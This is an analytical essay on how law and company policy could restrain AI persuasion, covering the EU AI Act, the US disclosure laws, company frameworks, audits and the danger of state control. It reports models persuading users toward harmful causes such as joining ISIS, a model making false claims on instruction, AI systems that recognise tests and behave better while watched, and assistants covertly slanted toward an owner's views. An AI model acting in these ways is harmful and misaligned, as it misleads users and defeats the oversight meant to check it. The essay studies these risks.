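Selective use of facts might count as a deceptive technique. The guidelines draw on EU consumer law, under which a seller can mislead people with accurate information by presenting it in a distorting way. The chatbot that gave a voter eight true findings about the sugar tax and left out three could therefore meet the condition on technique, and perhaps the one on distortion if she changed her vote. It is much harder to say what harm she suffered. The guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harms, and add that these can combine with harm to society. They don't settle whether damage to a fair vote is enough by itself. Denemark (2025) calls "significant harm" ambiguous in *Regulating the Unseen*, his analysis of AI and disinformation.

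A sincere actor benefits most from the condition on harm. The Commission's examples of systems that aren't banned include a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to give up bad habits such as smoking. Quitting may be unpleasant for a while, but the long-term health benefits outweigh that. By the same reasoning, the foundation director's assistant could hide its aim and leave out inconvenient studies, because fewer parents would hit their children as a result. If a rival secretly encouraged parents to hit their children, an authority that agreed with the director could find significant harm. The ban therefore restrains sincere actors mainly when the authorities disagree with them about what is good for people, although consumer or data protection law might still apply when they agree.

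National market surveillance authorities, which also police unsafe products, enforce the ban. They can act on their own initiative or after a complaint from anyone. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €7 billion. A fine that large ought to deter a company that expects to be caught, but people rarely complain about persuasion they haven't noticed, so the authorities would have to find it some other way.

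Governments face weaker penalties. Each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined at all, and fines for EU institutions are capped at €1.5 million. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and a government might well run a wartime persuasion programme under that exemption.

### Europe's code for advanced models and its rules on political adverts

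The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to addressing the worry that AI could manipulate whole populations. Its safety chapter, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists four risks that developers of the most advanced models must examine: harmful manipulation, biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control.

The code defines this risk as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The definition covers persuasion as well as deception, and it doesn't require proof that a particular person was harmed. The chapter also covers a developer's use of its own model, so a company that used its assistant to distort the public's beliefs or behaviour in this way would fall within the definition.

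However, the code sets no limit on how persuasive a model may be. Signatories write their own safety frameworks, choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, test their models before release and report to the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising such models. A company that sincerely thought its assistant was improving public opinion could judge the risk acceptable. Having to defend that judgement in writing to the AI Office would restrain the company somewhat, but the office would depend heavily on what the company told it. The experts who chaired the drafting wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They warned in July 2025 that nobody there was assigned to follow developments in frontier AI.

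The drafters expected these obligations to cover about 5 to 15 companies. Signing is voluntary, but the underlying legal duties apply either way. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2025), a law firm's blog, a company that doesn't sign must show compliance in another way and may face closer scrutiny. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, the part that deals with manipulation.

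Separate EU rules for political adverts have applied since October 2025. Sponsors must label an advert as political and explain how they targeted it, including any use of AI. They may not profile people using sensitive data such as ethnicity or political opinions, and they need explicit consent to target people using other personal data. Google and Meta stopped selling political adverts in the EU rather than comply.

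These rules do little about persuasion by conversation, because a chatbot hardly needs a profile of the user to be persuasive. It is also unclear whether they would cover a company that slanted its own assistant's ordinary answers, since nobody would be buying an advert.

### Disclosure laws in the United States

California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It applies on websites with at least ten million American visitors a month, and clearly disclosing the bot is enough to comply. The law doesn't assign any agency to look for hidden bots, so enforcement mostly depends on the state's attorney general. A newer California law requires companion chatbots to identify themselves as AI if a reasonable person could take them for human. The EU's AI Act has a similar requirement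 for chatbots in general.

Such laws would have covered accounts like those in the Zurich experiment if the accounts had tried to influence Californians' votes. But the laws require only an AI label, which made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. Disclosing the purpose did make a difference there, but the laws don't require it. The foundation director could comply by putting "AI assistant" at the top of the screen.

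A law that required persuaders to reveal their purpose would do more, but the US constitution limits how far it could go. In 1988 the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell donors what share of their gifts reached the charity, though it said a state could make fundraisers disclose that they were professionals. In 1995 it ruled that Ohio could not fine a woman for handing out anonymous leaflets opposing a school tax. But in 2010 it upheld a requirement that campaign adverts name their sponsor.

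Judging by these cases, a short factual notice such as "This AI is run by the campaign for Measure 4" has a fair chance of surviving a court challenge. A requirement to mention the other side's best arguments probably doesn't, because it would force speakers to make their opponents' case. Courts have not yet settled how far the constitution protects language model output, so lawmakers can't be sure whether they are regulating a product or somebody's speech.

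### What AI companies forbid

OpenAI once treated persuasion as a danger comparable to cyberattacks. Its Preparedness Framework sets out how the company handles models that could cause severe harm, and the first version, published in 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risks. At that time, OpenAI said it would not release any model it rated above "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025).

The second version, from April 2025, dropped persuasion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) fully tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria:

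1. There is a plausible way for it to lead to severe harm.
2. OpenAI can measure it.
3. The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. The harm wasn't already possible with the tools of about 2021.
5. The harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy.

Persuasion fits these criteria badly. Beliefs usually change slowly, many of the changes fade, and it would be hard to trace thousands of deaths to a chatbot's arguments. This is a reasonable case for leaving persuasion off a list of sudden catastrophes, but a weaker one for dropping it altogether, because the framework also lists research categories for dangers that don't yet meet the criteria. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that persuasion isn't on that list either. The criteria also exclude, almost by definition, the harm Barnes described,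 in which society gradually becomes worse at correcting its mistakes.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, said the company would instead address persuasion through its Model Spec (which describes how its models should behave), a restriction on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse. The old rule could have stopped OpenAI from releasing a very persuasive model, whereas the campaigning restriction and the misuse investigations restrict only its customers. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

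OpenAI may soon replace the April 2025 version of its framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a new version was on the way. The reported reason was that the Astra model had come close to a critical level of ability in cybersecurity, which is unrelated to persuasion. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still referred readers to the 2025 framework.

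In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets levels of ability that call for extra safeguards. A model reaches the level for manipulation if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and so cause harm on a severe scale. Google tests its own models and reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any of the framework's critical levels. The tests could give warning of a jump in persuasive ability, but they would do little to restrain Google if its own leaders wanted to influence users, because those leaders would also decide whether that was misuse.

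Anthropic and OpenAI have both written rules that limit how their models may influence people and promote the company's interests. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 and used to train Claude, allows the model to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound argument, and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion. Under the constitution, influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing is a warning sign. The constitution also says that Claude should give Anthropic's interests no special weight when it advises people, and should assess the company's products and policy positions as candidly as anyone else's. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid the assistant to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal or to steer users towards an agenda of its own, including by selective emphasis or leaving out viewpoints.

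If models followed these rules, the company in the earlier example could not use them to secretly favour its own arguments about AI regulation. The rules go further than any of the laws above because they cover omission and apply even where there is no harm. But each company writes its own rules, can change them, and trains its own models on them. Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models, so a version built for a particular client could behave differently.

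Models also don't always follow the rules. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released shortly after publishing the constitution, made many false claims when researchers told it to promote conspiracy theories and allowed it to lie. OpenAI calls its Model Spec a public reference point that people can use to understand and criticise its approach. If a company is sincere, the main use of such documents may be that employees and journalists can compare its products with its promises.

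### Testing for harmful persuasion

Outsiders can check some of a model's behaviour without the company's help. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety research group FAR.AI, tested whether leading models would try to persuade a simulated user on 600 topics, from harmless opinions about cake to serious crimes.

Every model tried to persuade on the harmless topics, and many also did so on the harmful ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for joining the terrorist group ISIS. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, still tried to persuade in about 30% of cases on the most ethically fraught topics. GPT-4o refused to persuade on between 10% and 40% of the clearly harmful topics, but on almost none after the researchers removed its safeguards. The researchers told Google about their results, and a later version of Gemini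 2.5 tried to argue for the extreme positions less often, by at least 50 percentage points.

Google's response shows that an inexpensive outside test can change a product quickly. The researchers measured the models' attempts to persuade because even a few successes would be serious when the subject is terrorism, and because trying such arguments on real people would be unethical. The results therefore don't show how many people the models would have convinced.

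A test like this catches recruiters for terrorism, but it would miss the foundation director, because her topic is benign and a model that refused to argue against hitting children would seem faulty. Any refusal test needs a list of causes that models shouldn't argue for, and sincere actors' causes are seldom on it. A developer that wanted to persuade people could also remove the refusals from its own copy of the model.

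### Truthfulness standards

Barnes wanted to certify which AI systems are honest. Her *Risks from AI persuasion* describes four ways to intervene. Society could avoid building very persuasive systems or limit the time people spend with them. It could learn to tell manipulative systems from informative ones, then ban or label the manipulative ones. It could build AI filters that people use to screen what they read. It could also give people other defences, such as training in critical thinking and ways to check that they are talking to a human.

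She preferred labels and filters because limiting the technology seemed hard when everyone was excited about building it, and she doubted that critical thinking could keep up with it. She asked AI companies to train models towards truthfulness, neutrality and well-founded confidence instead of a particular set of values. She also asked them to ban persuasive uses of their products, avoid training on simple customer ratings, and open their systems to audits. In her optimistic scenario, independent groups write the standards, and industry bodies or governments enforce them. Most people use a browser extension that hides anything not written by a certified human or a certified truthful AI.

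Later experiments support part of this plan, since GPT-4o was much less able to promote conspiracy theories when instructed to be accurate. But a certificate that ruled out only false statements could make true but misleading statements more persuasive, because people who knew each claim was true would have more trust in the selection of claims.

Standards for selection are much harder to write. Barnes expected certified systems to avoid risk by reporting what different groups believe instead of answering directly. That works for questions about abortion, but it is a poor answer for a parent asking whether a vaccine is safe. In her less hopeful central scenario, people can't agree on what truthfulness means, and companies respond to a law on explainable AI by training their systems to give reasons that merely sound plausible.

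A sincere actor might welcome a truthfulness standard because it believes it is telling the truth. The director's first version presented only accurate evidence and could probably have passed. Her later versions left out studies to persuade a few more parents. If the standard also required her staff to have a certifier check each new version, she would have to include those studies or lose the certificate.

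### Published instructions and outside audits

A company could publish the instructions its assistant receives, as xAI does with many of Grok's. This takes little effort and would expose the crudest kind of slant. But it wouldn't reveal behavior that the instructions don't call for, such as Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's opinions. Readers would also need a way to check that the published text is complete and in use.

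An auditor could compare the instructions a company publishes with those on its servers, and examine what training rewarded. The auditor could also ask the assistant matched questions, such as one about a bill the company supports and one about a similar bill it opposes. The most direct check is to read what the assistant tells real users. The covert chatbot that Velez and colleagues built mentioned basic income in 3.4% of conversations, so an auditor who read 87 randomly chosen conversations would have had about a 95% chance of seeing at least one mention (1 − 0.966⁸⁷ ≈ 0.95). If the assistant mentioned its subject in one conversation in a thousand, the auditor would need to read about 3,000 for the same chance.

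One remark in favour of basic income proves nothing, so the auditor would have to notice that such remarks kept appearing and favoured the same side. Omissions would be even harder to notice. Reading real conversations also intrudes on users' privacy. Artificial test questions avoid this intrusion, but the Commission's guidelines mention AI systems that learn to recognise a test and behave better until it ends.

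OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) work inside the company to assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They follow agreed rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Similar assessments could also check for political and commercial slant, and they would apply to the developer itself, which most other measures don't. But OpenAI invited these assessors, and a company with something to hide could decline to invite any.

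### Monitoring and competition

AI companies already watch for customers who use their models to run influence campaigns, which is how OpenAI caught the Russian and Iranian operations. A company can see patterns that no single recipient would notice, such as one account producing thousands of political messages under different names, but it can't monitor what people do with models they have downloaded. Monitoring also gives the company detailed knowledge of its users' politics. The EU guidelines accept that developers may check for misuse, but say this should not become general surveillance of customers.

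Competition between assistants would limit the influence of a slanted one without anyone having to read users' conversations. A person who asks two assistants the same question may notice that one of them left something out. This works only if the assistants differ and people can switch between them. Barnes expected users to become locked in, because it is inconvenient to replace an assistant that manages someone's accounts and remembers their affairs. A right to transfer those records to a competing assistant would help, but not in countries where the government allows only one.

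### Where the rules stop

Most of these measures restrain an AI company's customers better than they restrain the company, and governments least of all:

| Measure | Customers | The AI company | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU manipulation ban | Yes, if significant harm is likely | Yes, if significant harm is likely | Partly: fines are optional and national security is exempt |
| EU code of practice | No | Yes, but it judges its own risks | No |
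| EU rules on political adverts | Yes | Unclear for ordinary answers | Partly |
| OpenAI's limits on political use | Yes | No | Only as customers |
| Behaviour rules for Claude and ChatGPT | Yes, if the model obeys them | Yes, but it can change them | Only as customers |

These rules partly reflect who writes them. A company can easily forbid campaigns to use its model, and loses little revenue by doing so. A ban on the company itself influencing its users is harder to enforce, because the staff who would have to report a breach may share the beliefs that motivated it. Governments readily regulate companies and foreign agents. For example, the US order on ideology in AI binds suppliers and lets the government judge what counts as neutral.

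An older American rule forbids federal agencies to spend money on propaganda that Congress hasn't authorised, including messages that hide an agency's authorship. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that the Environmental Protection Agency had broken this rule by writing a message in support of its clean water regulation and asking supporters to post it from their own accounts. The message reached about 1.8 million people, who couldn't tell that the agency had written it.

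The officials presumably believed in clean water, and their message was mild. The auditors still found a violation, because the rule only required them to establish who wrote the message, not whether it was true or harmful. That makes the rule a better model than the EU's ban for restraining sincere actors. A version for AI could forbid governments and companies to influence what an assistant tells people about a public question without disclosing it. The penalty would have to be heavier, since the agency had to do little more than report its violation.

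### The danger of letting the state decide

The main argument against tighter rules is that they would let officials choose which views an AI may promote. A slant introduced by one company affects that company's users, who can leave, but a legal definition of harm or truth binds every company. If the definition is wrong or self-serving, it also binds the competing assistants that might have corrected it. China's rule on socialist values already works this way. Its stated purposes are national security and the public interest, which any democracy might also cite.

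Barnes favoured standards but also saw this danger. In two of her scenarios, Western governments require assistants to pass on official guidance about elections and which sources to trust. In one of them, a government bans AI characters that promote conspiracy theories, and some people conclude that it is killing the AIs that have worked out the truth. She also noted that social media companies had taken down posts suggesting that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, an idea that fact-checkers had wrongly treated as a conspiracy theory.

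The argument is strong against truthfulness certificates and against bans that depend on harm. An official who applies the EU's ban has to decide whether getting people to quit smoking, distrust a vaccine or oppose a war is good for them. The argument is weaker against rules that require companies to publish instructions and admit auditors, because an official only has to check whether the company has complied.

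Even those duties give a government some leverage. A regulator that chooses the auditors could send hostile ones to companies whose assistants criticise the government. Executives who know this may soften their assistants' answers without an order. Having several independent groups do the audits, including some that the company's critics trust, would reduce this risk. So would letting companies challenge findings in court.

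The duty to publish could also apply to the state. If officials ask a company to change how its assistant answers questions about a vaccine or a war, both sides could be required to enter the request in a public register, with a short delay where security requires it. Officials could still make sensible requests, such as correcting a wrong polling date, while opponents, journalists and courts could challenge others.
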